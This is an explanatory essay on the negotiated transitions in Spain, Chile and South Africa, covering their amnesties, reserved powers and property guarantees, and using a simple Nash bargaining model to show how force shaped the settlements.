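# Negotiated transitions that left unjust power and property in place, and their use as precedents for AI governance

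## Three regimes that ended by agreement

In a negotiated (or pacted) transition, the old rulers and their opponents agree on the terms of a change of regime, because neither side has defeated the other and so neither can dictate them. In Germany in 1945, by contrast, the Allies destroyed the Nazi state, occupied the country and put its surviving leaders on trial. Spain after 1975, Chile after 1988 and South Africa after 1990 are among the best-known negotiated transitions. In each, a government that had ruled by force gave way to a freely elected one. In return, the opponents of the old order accepted that many of its agents would never stand trial, that some of its people would remain in public office, and that most of the wealth acquired under it would stay with its owners.

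All three transitions involved bloodshed. Political killings were far more common in Spain's transition than in Greece's or Portugal's in the same decade, and in South Africa they continued almost without a break through nearly four years of talks. The negotiators feared something worse, a civil war or a military takeover.

### Spain, 1975–1978

General Francisco Franco won the Spanish Civil War of 1936–1939 and ruled until his death on 20 November 1975. He allowed only one party, the National Movement, and one trade union organisation, run by the state. *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur la promotion de la vérité* (de Greiff, 2014), a report to the UN Human Rights Council on the legacy of the war and the dictatorship, listed executions, torture, arbitrary detention, disappearances, forced labour and exile. Spain had never officially counted the victims. A government map of burial sites recorded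 2,382 graves, which may hold the remains of more than 45,000 people.

The opposition worked underground or in exile. Its largest organisations were the Communist Party, the Socialist Party and their trade unions, all of them illegal. It also included student groups, liberal Catholic clergy and Catalan and Basque nationalists. The Basque separatist group ETA used terrorism, and in 1973 it assassinated the prime minister, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, a hardliner whom Franco had counted on to continue the regime. Bonime-Blanc observes in *Constitution Making and Democratization* that his death left the succession as head of government wide open.

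Franco had already chosen Prince Juan Carlos as the next head of state. The new king at first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, whose reforms of January 1976 would have let most political groups, but not the communists, hold private meetings. The reforms satisfied hardly anyone, and in July the king replaced him with Adolfo Suárez, a little-known official of the regime. Much of the opposition wanted a *ruptura*, a clean break with Francoism that would include a referendum on the monarchy, but Suárez offered to dismantle Franco's system through its own laws.

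He used the Political Reform Act. Franco's own parliament, the Cortes, passed it on 18 November 1976 by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions, and so voted to replace itself. In a referendum on 15 December, 94 percent of voters approved it, on a turnout of 78 percent. *Ley 1/1977, de 4 de enero, para la Reforma Política* (BOE, 1977) gave all adult Spaniards the vote for a lower house of 350 deputies and for 207 senators, and let the king appoint additional senators up to a fifth of the elected number. The new Cortes could then rewrite the constitution by absolute majority, subject to another referendum. Formally, the act was another of Franco's Fundamental Laws, the statutes that served him in place of a constitution, so the regime changed without breaking its own laws. Bonime-Blanc calls this method *autoruptura*, a break the system made with itself.

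Suárez legalised the parties in 1977, and several senior officers resigned in protest when he included the communists. On 15 June Spain held its first free election in more than four decades. Suárez's centrist party won 165 of the 350 seats, the Socialists 118, the Communists 20, and the Popular Alliance, led by a former minister of Franco's, 16. The new parliament passed an amnesty law in October and then drafted a constitution. The drafting panel included communists, socialists, centrists, a Catalan nationalist and Franco's former minister. On 6 December 1978, 92 percent of voters approved the constitution, and it took effect on 29 December. Part of the army never accepted the changes, and a group of officers attempted a coup on 23 February 1981 but failed.

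### Chile, 1973–1990

Chile, unlike Spain, had a long record of elected government before its dictatorship. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the socialist president elected in 1970. A junta of the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police took all executive and legislative power, and the army's commander, General Augusto Pinochet, dominated it. The junta closed Congress, banned the parties and used a secret police force against its opponents. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) reports that the official truth commission later attributed close to 3,000 killings to the military, including those of nearly 1,000 people who disappeared. In 1978 the junta decreed an amnesty that covered its own agents. Over the same years its economists sold almost every state-owned company, opened the country to foreign trade and privatised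 the pension system.

The junta also wanted its work to outlast its rule. Appointed lawyers and officials drafted a constitution in closed sessions, and Pinochet put it to a vote on 11 September 1980, the seventh anniversary of the coup. Parties were still illegal, the press was censored, there was no electoral register, and the regime picked every official who counted the ballots. It announced that 67 percent had voted in favour. The constitution's permanent articles set out a restricted democracy that would begin in March 1990. Its transitional articles kept Pinochet and the junta in power until then. They also required the junta to name a single candidate for the next eight-year presidential term in 1988, and voters could accept or reject that candidate.

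Everyone expected Pinochet to be the candidate and to win. But the economy collapsed in 1981–82, with unemployment near 30 percent, and mass protests began in 1983. Freedom House's *Enabling Environments for Civic Movements and the Dynamics of Democratic Transition* (2008) recounts that civic groups and trade unions led the protests, joined by the Catholic Church, which had defended victims of the regime since the 1970s. By 1986 it was fairly clear that neither demonstrations nor guerrilla attacks would bring down the government. Most of the opposition decided instead to contest the plebiscite under Pinochet's rules. Seventeen parties, from the Christian Democrats to the Socialists, formed a coalition, the Concertación, to campaign for a no vote. The Communists kept calling for popular rebellion almost to the end.

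In the plebiscite of 5 October 1988, the no side won with 55 percent to Pinochet's 43. Under the constitution, his defeat led to open elections a year later and left him in office for another seventeen months. During that time the government, the Concertación and the more moderate of the two right-wing parties negotiated amendments to the constitution, with no more than thirty people taking an active part. The amendments lifted the ban on Marxist parties, made most later amendments easier to pass, and added elected senators but kept the appointed ones. Voters approved the package in July 1989 with 85 percent in favor. In December the Concertación's candidate, the Christian Democrat Patricio Aylwin, won the presidency with 55 percent. Pinochet handed over the presidency to him on 11 March 1990 but stayed on as commander-in-chief of the army.

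Chile fits the definition of a negotiated transition less neatly than Spain does. Montes and Vial consider the 1989 amendments too slight to count as a full pact for the return to democracy, which had already begun with the plebiscite. The opposition also accepted much that it never bargained over. The junta had written the amnesty in 1978 and the constitution in 1980, and Aylwin's coalition took office under both.

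### South Africa, 1990–1996

South Africa had parliamentary elections throughout, but the black majority could not vote in them. From 1948 the National Party, which white voters kept in office, built apartheid, a system of laws that classified people by race and used that classification to determine where they could live, what land they could own and whether they could take part in politics. The government banned the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement, in 1960, and went on to kill, imprison or drive into exile most of its leaders. Nelson Mandela spent 27 years in prison. The ANC had an armed wing and a close alliance with the South African Communist Party. Its supporters fought those of a rival, the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu movement led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, in Natal and in the townships around Johannesburg.

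Officials had been meeting Mandela secretly since the 1980s. The process became public on 2 February 1990, when President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and other organisations. The government released Mandela nine days later. In August the ANC suspended its armed struggle, and the government agreed to release certain categories of political prisoners. Formal talks among nineteen groups, the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA), began in December 1991. The participants quickly agreed on a united, non-racial state with a bill of rights that courts could enforce, but not on who should write its constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly to decide by a two-thirds majority. The National Party wanted the parties to negotiate the text first and the existing parliament to enact it. If there had to be an assembly, it wanted a three-quarters majority, followed by a compulsory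 coalition government.

CODESA broke down over this in May 1992. In June attackers, most of them Zulu hostel dwellers, killed 45 residents of the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the government of complicity and left the talks altogether. In September soldiers of Ciskei, one of the nominally independent black "homelands", shot dead 28 ANC supporters at Bisho. Later that month the government and the ANC signed a Record of Understanding that settled the central dispute. The government accepted an elected assembly, and the ANC accepted that principles fixed beforehand would bind the assembly and that a coalition would govern in the meantime.

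Talks among 26 groups opened in April 1993. Within days a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, a hugely popular ANC and Communist leader, and fear of what might follow hurried the negotiators into setting an election date. They completed an interim constitution in November. On 22 December the white-dominated parliament passed it by 247 votes to 45 (Peace Accords Matrix, *Interim Constitution Accord*), and so, like Spain's old legislature, enacted the law that ended it.

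In the election of April 1994, the first in which South Africans of every race could vote, the ANC won 252 of the 400 seats, the National Party 82 and Inkatha 43. Mandela became president. The interim constitution entitled any party with 20 seats to a place in the cabinet and any party with 80 to a deputy president, so de Klerk became a deputy president. The new parliament adopted a permanent constitution without the power-sharing rules on 8 May 1996, and the National Party announced the next day that it would leave the government. The Constitutional Court sent the text back once for changes, and the constitution came into force on 4 February 1997.

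### What stayed in place

An amnesty is a law that bars prosecution for past crimes. Spain's *Ley 46/1977, de 15 de octubre, de Amnistía* (BOE, 1977) covered the political offences of Franco's opponents and, in its second article, offences that officials and police had committed against people's rights. A policeman who had beaten a detainee in 1970 therefore could not be prosecuted for it.

A reserved power is an office, veto or voting rule that preserves the old regime's influence after free elections. Chile's Senate, for example, had nine appointed seats, four of which went to former commanders of the army, navy, air force and police. Grandfathering means exempting those who already hold a position from a rule that binds newcomers, as when a city bans new factories from a district but lets existing ones keep operating.

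| Country | Prosecution | Political power | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1977 amnesty for opponents and officials alike | Franco's chosen king; army and courts without a purge | Owners largely kept what they held |
| Chile | Junta's own 1978 amnesty still in force | Appointed senators; military chiefs the president could not freely dismiss | Privatisations and market economy kept |
| South Africa | Amnesty for those who applied and disclosed political crimes | Cabinet seats by right, planned to last until 1999 | Constitutional protection for owners; compensation for expropriation |

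The word "concession" covers different things here. Some entries were terms that one side demanded and the other granted, like the South African cabinet seats. Others were matters that nobody reopened. Leaving something in place was not always a sacrifice. The Concertación's economists, for example, had come to think that much of Pinochet's economic model was worth keeping.

Every entry depends on a baseline, the starting distribution of power, property and rights against which people count their gains and losses. Suppose that in 1960 the South African state evicted a black family from its farm and sold the land to a white buyer. If the baseline is 1993, giving the farm back takes something from the present owner, who can reasonably ask for payment. If it is 1959, the same transfer returns the farm to the family that lost it, and paying the present owner looks like a reward for having profited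 from the eviction. The negotiators mostly started from 1993, although hardly anyone in the ANC thought the distribution of land that year was just.

When is it defensible to take an unjust distribution as the starting point for peaceful change, and what does accepting it commit people to later? An answer to the first question does not settle the second. Someone may believe that Spain's deputies were right to vote for the amnesty in 1977 and also that a judge forty years later should be free to set it aside. Someone else may think the bargain was a bad one but that those who made it must keep their side because they accepted the peace it brought.

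It also matters who accepted each agreement. In South Africa, the ANC and the National Party often treated an agreement between themselves as sufficient, whatever the smaller parties said. Chile's voters approved the 1989 amendments with 85 percent in favor, but Montes and Vial attribute that result to trust in the party leaders who recommended the changes, since few people knew or cared much about the constitutional details.

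## Why the two sides settled, and how force set the terms

When talks began, the governments of Spain, Chile and South Africa still commanded their armies. Their opponents had no prospect of defeating those armies in battle, but they could make the countries expensive and dangerous to govern. Political scientists who followed the transitions of the 1970s and 1980s tried to explain how two sides in that position reach a settlement. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, provides a rough way to calculate the terms.

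### Splits inside the regime

The most influential account of the pact is O'Donnell and Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), which grew out of a research project on southern Europe and Latin America. It divides a dictatorship's supporters into hardliners and softliners. Hardliners believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue, if necessary behind a democratic façade. Softliners may have been just as willing to use repression in the early years, but they have come to think that the regime will soon have to restore some freedoms and hold elections of some kind. In Spain, Adolfo Suárez became a softliner.

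O'Donnell and Schmitter argue that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with a serious division within the regime. Opponents alone cannot force out a regime whose members stay united and are willing and able to repress them. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, agreed that a split is necessary but thought scholars had paid too little attention to its causes. Some officials become reformers only because outside pressure has convinced them that they will lose more by holding on to power.

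In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who took part in the same project, explained why a split can open suddenly. A member of the ruling group must decide whether to join colleagues pressing for change. Those who join will suffer if too few others do, but those who stay loyal will be on the losing side if enough others join. So a person whose interests have not changed may switch as soon as the others look likely to. An economic crisis, strong foreign pressure or the approaching death of a ruler can have this effect, and in Spain everyone could see Franco's death coming.

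The opposition is divided too. Mainwaring, drawing on earlier work by O'Donnell, distinguished opportunists, who are mostly former supporters of the regime, from moderates and from maximalists, who refuse to negotiate with it about anything. A pact is typically a deal between softliners and moderates. *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks* (Linz and Stepan, 1996) described this as a game with four players, since each negotiating group also has to contain the hardliners on its own side. For the game to work, the softliners need enough independence to negotiate over a long period, and the moderates need an organisation and followers who will accept the terms.

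Those followers matter because a government has little reason to talk to an opposition that cannot hurt it, or to trust the promises of one that cannot restrain its supporters. Trade unions can often do both, because a strike costs money every day it lasts and the union's leaders can end it. In South Africa the ANC showed both abilities within a year. *Who Pays for Peace?* (Hamber 1998) recounts how the ANC and its allies organised marches and stay-aways from work after the talks collapsed in 1992. After the shootings at Bisho, the ANC agreed to cancel two further marches, which helped bring the negotiators back. When Chris Hani's murder set off riots the following April, Mandela appealed for calm on television and restrained his supporters. This strengthened his position, because white South Africans had seen him control a crowd that their government could not.

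### What the negotiators left alone

O'Donnell and Schmitter defined a pact as an agreement, not always public, in which a select group sets rules for exercising power and its members guarantee one another's "vital interests". They acknowledged that pacts lead towards democracy by undemocratic means. A few leaders negotiate, keep some subjects off the agenda and try to limit their accountability to the wider public.

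In every transition to democracy that O'Donnell and Schmitter knew of, two interests had been safe: the property rights of the bourgeoisie, the class that owns businesses and other capital, and the armed forces, with their hierarchy and assets. They compared the process to a game of chess in which nobody may take the king, meaning bourgeois property, or hem in the queen, meaning the military. A new government might still expropriate the estates of an oligarchy or perhaps even nationalise the banks, as long as it did not endanger private ownership itself.

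The opposition had practical reasons to settle. Owners who feel threatened can stop investing, send their money abroad or, in the worst case, support a coup. Officers who expect to lose their institution can end the negotiations by force. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that even softliners would return to repression if the opposition threatened the army's chain of command or the property rights on which a capitalist economy rests. How much the officers feared depended partly on what they had done. In the later decades of Franco's rule, a political police force had carried out most of the direct repression, so Spanish officers had less reason to fear revenge than the Chilean officers whose units had tortured and killed.

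It is hard to protect anyone's interests in a democracy, because a majority can vote for almost anything. In Przeworski's example, party leaders may promise the rich that the top rate of income tax will never go above 53 percent, but they can change their minds, or lose office to people who made no such promise. He concluded that the old elite cannot obtain guarantees about results and has to settle for institutions that make bad results less likely. Swedish conservatives did this between 1902 and 1907. They saw that more men would get the vote, so they held out for proportional representation, which they expected to keep the Liberals and the Social Democrats from winning a majority. One of them, Bishop Gottfrid Billing, preferred a wider suffrage with strong guarantees to a narrower one with weak guarantees. Chile's appointed senators served the same purpose more crudely.

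Di Palma (1990), in *To Craft Democracies*, put more weight on the appeal of electoral competition itself. If elections are open and regular, a party that loses one can try again, and well-chosen rules may persuade even reluctant groups to take part. This fit Spain's Popular Alliance, which did badly in 1977 but became the main opposition party in 1982. The chance to win a later election offered much less to a policeman facing a murder charge.

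### The bargain in numbers

A simple model shows how force affects the terms of a deal. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two sides together, while a war would destroy 40 and leave the remaining 60 to the winner. With even odds, each side expects to get 30 from fighting. This is its disagreement point, the value it expects without a deal, and it will not accept less. The two disagreement points add up to 60, so avoiding war leaves a surplus of 40. If the sides split the surplus evenly, each gets 30 plus 20, or 50.

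Now suppose that the regime would win three times out of four. It expects 45 from a fight (three quarters of 60), and the opposition expects 15. After each adds its 20, the regime has 65 and the opposition 35. In general, if *V* is the value of peace, *c* the amount that fighting would destroy and *p* the regime's chance of winning, then:

regime's share = *p*(*V* − *c*) + *c*/2

The opposition gets the rest. This is a simple case of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950.

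| Situation | Regime's chance of winning | Expected from fighting (regime/opposition) | Agreed split (regime/opposition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.5 | 30/30 | 50/50 |
| Regime stronger | 0.75 | 45/15 | 65/35 |
| Regime after disarming | 0.1 | 6/54 | 26/74 |

The formula assumes that both sides know the odds and what they would lose by fighting. It also assumes that they care only about averages, so a certain 30 is worth as much to them as a 50% chance of 60. Each side acts as a single person would, and the two are equally good at bargaining, so they split the surplus evenly. They can also divide the prize into portions of any size. Real negotiators often cannot, because some issues, such as whether to hold a murder trial, have no middle option. Failure to agree may also lead to ten more years of dictatorship rather than war. The method still applies, but the disagreement points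 must then reflect what each side expects from those years.

When a failure to agree becomes more painful for one side, the terms move against it. Suppose foreign sanctions lower the stronger regime's payoff by 10 for as long as there is no deal. Its disagreement point falls from 45 to 35, the surplus grows to 50, and the split changes from 65/35 to 60/40. South Africa's government was under this kind of pressure. Hamber points to the European and American sanctions of 1985 and 1986, the border wars, and the cost of policing a country full of strikes and boycotts. He reports that in 1989 the US government gave de Klerk a year to end the state of emergency, release political prisoners and lift the ban on the liberation movement. But the ANC's alternatives were getting worse too. Its old ally, the Soviet Union, was collapsing, and in February 1992 the successor state, Russia, established full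 diplomatic relations with Pretoria.

The prospect of larger gains can also lead people to negotiate. O'Donnell and Schmitter note that in Spain, a business class that had done well under Franco came to support a transition, partly because it saw one as a requirement for joining the European Community. In the model, such a prospect raises the value of peace, so both sides can gain from a deal even if neither has become weaker.

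The formula gives the same result however the regime gained its strength. A junta might seize power illegally and then tax the population to pay for a bigger army. If this improves its odds from one in two to three in four, its share rises by 15, at the expense of the people who paid for the army. The model predicts what the two sides will sign but gives no reason to think the agreement is fair. The economist James Buchanan was willing to start a social contract from a distribution that rested on force, while the philosopher David Gauthier wanted to remove the gains from coercion first.

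Violence during talks can strengthen a side's bargaining position, as a bigger army would. Hamber describes how right-wing elements in the National Party set up a "third force" of security agents and funded Inkatha paramilitaries, who attacked the liberation movement and civilians while the government was negotiating. Hamber judges that de Klerk largely ignored this. Political opportunists on all sides also used violence to gain leverage. But as details of the covert operations came out, the National Party lost support and legitimacy, and from September 1992 the ANC held the stronger position.

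Linz and Stepan described a similar pattern among armies that give up power. An army can demand less in exchange for leaving when it faces a serious threat as an institution and when the democratic forces are strong. Chile's army was united and undefeated in 1990, and it kept much of its power. Argentina's generals were in a much worse position after losing the Falklands War in 1982, but Mainwaring observes that even they protected some of their interests.

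### Why the regime would not disarm on a promise

The 65/35 deal can fail if it requires the regime to give up control of the soldiers and police. Suppose the regime's chance of winning a fight would then fall to 0.1. It would expect only 6 from fighting, and the opposition would expect 54. Because 54 is more than the 35 the opposition had accepted, the opposition could credibly threaten to fight unless the regime agreed to new terms. A new bargain would leave the regime with 26 and give the opposition 74. The regime can foresee this, and 26 is less than the 45 it can expect by fighting now, so it refuses to disarm.

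This is a commitment problem, and it makes both sides worse off, because each would have preferred 65/35 to a fight. It can arise even if the opposition's leaders are sincere, because they cannot prove they will feel the same way in ten years and cannot bind their successors.

Guarantees are the usual remedy, and the model can be used to estimate roughly how strong they must be. Let *q* be the chance that the original deal holds, and suppose the regime gets 26 if it doesn't. Disarming is then at least as good for the regime as fighting if 65*q* + 26(1 − *q*) is at least 45, so *q* must be at least about 0.49. On these numbers, the regime can disarm even if it thinks its opponents are slightly more likely than not to break their word. It could also give up only part of its strength. If it kept about a 42 percent chance of winning a fight, a new bargain would still leave it with 45.

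Pinochet's continued command of the army after 1990 was a protection of this second sort. South Africa's negotiators relied more on rules, such as the principles that bound the elected assembly. A written rule does little to protect the old elite unless breaking it would have serious consequences for the new majority, such as splitting the governing coalition, frightening investors or bringing the army back into politics. So constitutional guarantees often depend on power that the old elite still holds outside the constitution, and they may weaken as that power declines.

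In practice the two sides often misjudge the odds, and Przeworski came to think that transitions depend on these mistakes. He explained why with a three-move game in *Democratization Revisited*, a talk published by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). A dictator decides whether to open the system a little. If he does, the opposition can accept the limited role on offer or mobilise its supporters for full democracy. If it mobilises, the dictator must repress it or give way.

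Przeworski's explanation for the transitions that did happen is that dictators overestimate their control. If everyone foresaw the outcome, there would be no transition. When a dictator is able to repress, the opposition knows it and accepts a limited role, so the country gets a somewhat broader dictatorship. When he is too weak to repress, the opposition would mobilise and win, but he can see that in advance and never opens up. Dictators who do open up think they can let a few people in and keep the rest out, and they expect to win the elections they call. Przeworski recalled that Pinochet still believed he would win the plebiscite while officials were counting the votes.

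The assumption that each side acts as one person is also unrealistic. In *Transitions by Agreement*, Colomer (1991) modeled Spain as six groups that differed over whether to continue Franco's regime, reform it or break with it. He found that a pact was possible when the groups, each pursuing its own strategy, would end up worse off than if they cooperated.

### How real the danger was

The model takes the odds and losses of a fight as given, but the negotiators had to guess them. If they overestimated the danger, they may have conceded more than they needed to.

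In Spain, historians' counts of political deaths between 1975 and the early 1980s range from about 500 to about 700, depending on what they include. ETA was responsible for the largest share and killed more than 90 people in 1980 alone. The far right also killed people, including five murdered by gunmen at a labour lawyers' office in Atocha Street, Madrid, on 24 January 1977. The violence fell far short of civil war, but ETA often targeted soldiers and police, and hardline officers blamed the new democracy for their deaths.

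On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led some 200 civil guards into the lower house of parliament and held the deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform early the next morning and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. Most commanders had waited in their barracks, and the plotters gave up later that day without having killed anyone. The attempt is strong evidence that some officers were prepared to act, even though it came more than three years after the amnesty and two years after the constitution. Those concessions had not won over the whole army. It is hard to say how much worse things would have been without the concessions, because the king's choice mattered so much that night.

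Chile's army threatened the new government openly but without bloodshed. On 19 December 1990, nine months after Aylwin took office, Pinochet put troops on alert and confined them to barracks nationwide, which the army called an exercise. On 28 May 1993, while Aylwin was in Europe, commandos in combat dress gathered around the army's headquarters, close to the presidential palace. Both times, one of the army's main grievances was an inquiry into about three million dollars in cheques it had paid to Pinochet's elder son. In 1993 it was also angry about court cases against officers for crimes under the dictatorship. The state dropped the matter of the cheques in 1995. These episodes show that the army was willing to intimidate an elected government over particular cases and that intimidation could work, but they are much weaker evidence that it was ready to take power again.

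The danger in South Africa was of a different order. Hamber cites the South African Institute of Race Relations, which counted 14,807 political deaths between February 1990 and April 1994, against 5,387 in the previous five years. That is around 290 a month during the negotiations, more than three times the earlier rate. Most of the victims died in fighting within and between communities and organisations, especially between ANC and Inkatha supporters. State agents had covertly sponsored some of this fighting.

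White extremists added to the fear. In 1993 the Afrikaner Resistance Movement (AWB), a far-right paramilitary group, drove an armed vehicle through the front window of the building where the talks were being held. Early in 1994 its members went to Bophuthatswana, another of the homelands, to help keep its leader in power. They killed several civilians, but the homeland's forces turned on them. In the last week before the election, AWB bombs killed twenty people. Hamber judges that by then nothing could have stopped the process, and that the defeat in Bophuthatswana had already destroyed the far right's image of invincibility.

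The South African figures are strong evidence that the killing was real, but not that each concession was necessary to stop it. A guarantee to white landowners, for example, could not directly end a feud between ANC and Inkatha supporters in Natal, though it could make the National Party and its voters more willing to sign. Lawrence Schlemmer and R. W. Johnson, whom Hamber quotes, thought the negotiators feared lasting damage to society more than a military coup. That fear gave the government as much reason to settle as the ANC had, since white South Africans would have had to live with the damage too.

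O'Donnell and Schmitter suspected that negotiators often took threats of a coup too seriously. Softliners begin by warning that they will cancel the reforms if the opposition asks for too much. This becomes a bluff as the transition goes on, because hardliners who staged a coup would have to overthrow the softliners too. Mainwaring likewise noted that softliners use the hardliners' threats to improve their own position. Unlike almost everyone else, O'Donnell and Schmitter therefore advised the opposition to increase its activity when a coup seemed near, to make repression less attractive. But they warned that the softliners might decide to support repression after all if the opposition threatened the army's command structure or private property, or if violence spread.

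Apart from Bolivia and the special case of Turkey, no successful coup interrupted any of the transitions they studied. Coups may have been rare only because people who feared them took care not to provoke them, so their rarity doesn't show that the danger was small. Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) also lists Czechoslovakia in 1968, Brazil in 1974 and Poland in 1981 as cases in which the breakdown of an authoritarian regime was reversed.

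More than twenty-five years later, Schmitter reported in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that none of the original cases had suddenly returned to autocracy, although several had come close. He also found that these democracies had changed the distribution of power and property much less than he would have expected from earlier history. Propertied groups discovered that an elected government protected their interests at least as well as a dictatorship had, and so lost a major reason to want the dictatorship back. Both sides of the argument can cite this finding. The owners may never have been in much danger, in which case the opposition could have asked for more, or they may have accepted democracy because the opposition had asked for so little.

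Critics on the left later accused the scholars who had favoured compromise of betrayal. Przeworski, who had been beaten by police at a student demonstration in Poland in 1957 and had seen democracy destroyed in Chile, was not sympathetic. He recalled that most members of the project were socialists of some kind, and that many found it painful to accept that ending a dictatorship might require compromises on social and economic policy. As they debated, Chile's dictatorship was killing systematically and Argentina's at random, and their first concern was to stop the killing. The charge of betrayal, he said, is easy to make once the dictators have gone. This is a good defence of compromising when nobody knew how strong the hardliners were, but a weaker defence of any particular term, especially one that lasted long after the danger had passed.

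## What the amnesties gave and what they asked in return

A policeman who has killed for a regime wants a guarantee that he will not go to prison. All three countries gave one, each in a different way. Spain's first elected parliament passed an amnesty that the left had demanded for its own prisoners. Chile's junta pardoned its agents twelve years before it gave up power. South Africa's negotiators promised an amnesty in the interim constitution and left the next parliament to set the conditions for receiving it.

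### Spain: an amnesty for everyone

Franco's opponents marched for amnesty in Spain in 1976 and 1977. They wanted the government to release political prisoners, let exiles come home and give sacked strikers their jobs back. The government granted this in stages. A decree-law of July 1976 pardoned political offences that had not endangered anyone's life. The text in the official gazette, BOE (1976), preserved the right of private individuals to sue for damages. In March 1977 the government extended the amnesty to people convicted of terrorism, some of whom had to leave the country. After the June election the communists proposed a wider amnesty, and by October six parliamentary groups, including the governing centrists, had agreed on a joint text.

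The lower house approved the amnesty law on 14 October by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions and one void vote (Congreso de los Diputados, 1977). The law's first article set different conditions for three periods (BOE).

| When the act began | Condition for amnesty |
|---|---|
| Before 15 December 1976 | Political intent, whatever the result of the act |
| 15 December 1976 to 15 June 1977 | Political intent, and the aim of restoring public freedoms or winning autonomy for Spain's peoples |
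| After that, up to 6 October 1977 | The same, and no serious violence against anyone's life or person |

The first two dates mark the referendum on the Political Reform Act and the first free election. "Whatever the result" included death, so an ETA gunman who had killed a policeman in 1975 could go free, though one who had done so in August 1977 could not.

The first article required a political motive, but the clauses in the second article that protected officials and police did not. Their wording covered a policeman who had tortured a prisoner out of personal spite as fully as one who had obeyed orders. Neither had to apply, confess or give his name. The law also left out the 1976 clause that had preserved civil claims.

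The regime's opponents got much more than their release. Dismissed civil servants returned to their posts with full seniority, though without back pay. Workers sacked for striking regained their rights, and the state paid their missing social security contributions. The courts had to decide each case within three months and clear criminal records, including those of people who had died. But soldiers whom the army had expelled for political reasons received pensions and not their old posts, which several speakers regretted. Donato Fuejo Lago, a socialist who had helped to prepare the bill, attributed the law's limits to conditions apparently set by the "de facto powers", which in Spain usually meant the army and its allies.

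Marcelino Camacho, a trade unionist whom Franco had imprisoned for years, spoke for the communists. He said they had called for national reconciliation since 1956 and had "buried our dead and our rancours". He asked how people who had been killing one another could be reconciled unless they wiped out that past for good. The Basque nationalist Xabier Arzallus described the law as a forgetting "by everyone for everyone". He also told the chamber about a young man he had seen in Bilbao less than two years earlier, who could barely walk after his time in a police station. The man's father had died after police torture in the late 1940s. Arzallus doubted that a law could make such memories fade.

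No speaker directly discussed the clauses on officials and police, and nobody asked for trials. The Popular Alliance abstained because it thought the law too lenient on terrorists. Its spokesman, Antonio Carro, argued that political crime had ceased to exist once Spaniards could vote, and that a responsible democracy could not keep pardoning the people who were trying to destroy it. Francisco Letamendia, of the Basque left, abstained because he thought the law too narrow. His voters saw amnesty as recognition that a people had been entitled to defend itself against a dictatorship by any means it had. He also wanted to replace the police forces inherited from Franco with new ones answerable to regional governments. Hipólito Gómez de las Roces, who also abstained, complained that the house had promised deputies seven days to propose amendments and had then voted without waiting.

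Defenders of the law argued that democracy needed it, without claiming that it was just. Rafael Arias-Salgado, speaking for the centrists, said that no amnesty could be fully just, but that Spain needed one to build a democracy that belonged to nobody in particular. Fuejo Lago said that the bill troubled him, but that he was voting for it because the new democracy might not survive a confrontation. He added that socialists would amend or replace it in better times.

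The law closed criminal cases but did not forbid anyone to write history, open graves or compensate victims. Under an unwritten understanding among the parties, later called the pact of forgetting (*pacto del olvido*), party leaders avoided using the civil war and the dictatorship against one another, and no government set up a truth commission or purged the police and the courts. The historian Santos Juliá objected to the name, pointing out that books and films about the war were plentiful in those years and that politicians who decide not to fight over the past have not forgotten it. His correction is fair as far as public debate goes, but it was little help to families whose relatives lay in unmarked graves. In parts of Navarre and La Rioja, families dug up the bodies themselves in the late 1970s, without any state programme.

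Spain gave its police immunity and in return got its prisoners and exiles back, along with a settlement that nearly every party had signed. It got no information, because the law didn't require anyone to provide any. The statute bound the courts until parliament changed it, while the pact bound only the politicians who had made it, for as long as they found it useful.

### Chile: a self-amnesty that outlived the junta

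Chile's Decree Law 2191, of 18 April 1978, was a self-amnesty, one that a regime grants to its own agents. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reproduced it in full in its judgment on the killing of Luis Almonacid, a communist schoolteacher. The preamble's stated reasons were that the country was at peace and old hostilities had lost their meaning. Section 1 pardoned anyone who had committed, aided or covered up a crime between 11 September 1973, the day of the coup, and 10 March 1978, unless they were already on trial or under sentence. That period included the worst of the repression. Of the 3,197 killings and disappearances that the state eventually recognised, 1,823 took place in 1973 alone.

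Section 2 extended the pardon to people whom military courts had convicted since the coup, so some of the junta's opponents benefited too. Section 3 excluded many offences, including armed robbery, fraud, arson, rape and drunk driving, but not ordinary murder, torture or the kidnapping of adults.

Section 4 of the decree excluded one numbered case before the Military Court of Santiago. Amnesty International (2021) explains that the decree therefore does not protect anyone involved in the assassination of Orlando Letelier, a foreign minister under Allende, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. A car bomb killed them in Washington in 1976. American prosecutors were pursuing the case, and ten days before the decree Chile had handed over Michael Townley, the secret police agent who planted the bomb. The United States was strong enough to make the junta leave these murders out of the pardon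 it gave itself.

The decree did not say at what stage of a case a judge should apply it. Mónica Madariaga, who had drafted it as justice minister, addressed this eight years later in a legal opinion, *Informe en Derecho* (1986). She argued that an amnesty forgives particular people for particular acts, so a judge must first find out what happened and who did it. She also held that the culprit still owed damages, which nobody could claim until an investigation had identified him. The higher courts had at first required a full investigation, but by 1986 the Supreme Court was ruling that the amnesty prevented one.

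The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report Nº 36/96* (1996) follows the case of 70 people who disappeared between 1974 and 1976. In August 1978, lawyers from the Archbishopric of Santiago brought charges against General Manuel Contreras, the head of the secret police. A civilian judge declined to hear a case against soldiers, so a military court took it over. That court left the case idle for eleven years and closed it under the amnesty decree in December 1989, the month in which Chileans elected Aylwin. The families appealed. On 24 August 1990, with Aylwin in office, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decree and ruled that judges must stop any investigation to which it applied.

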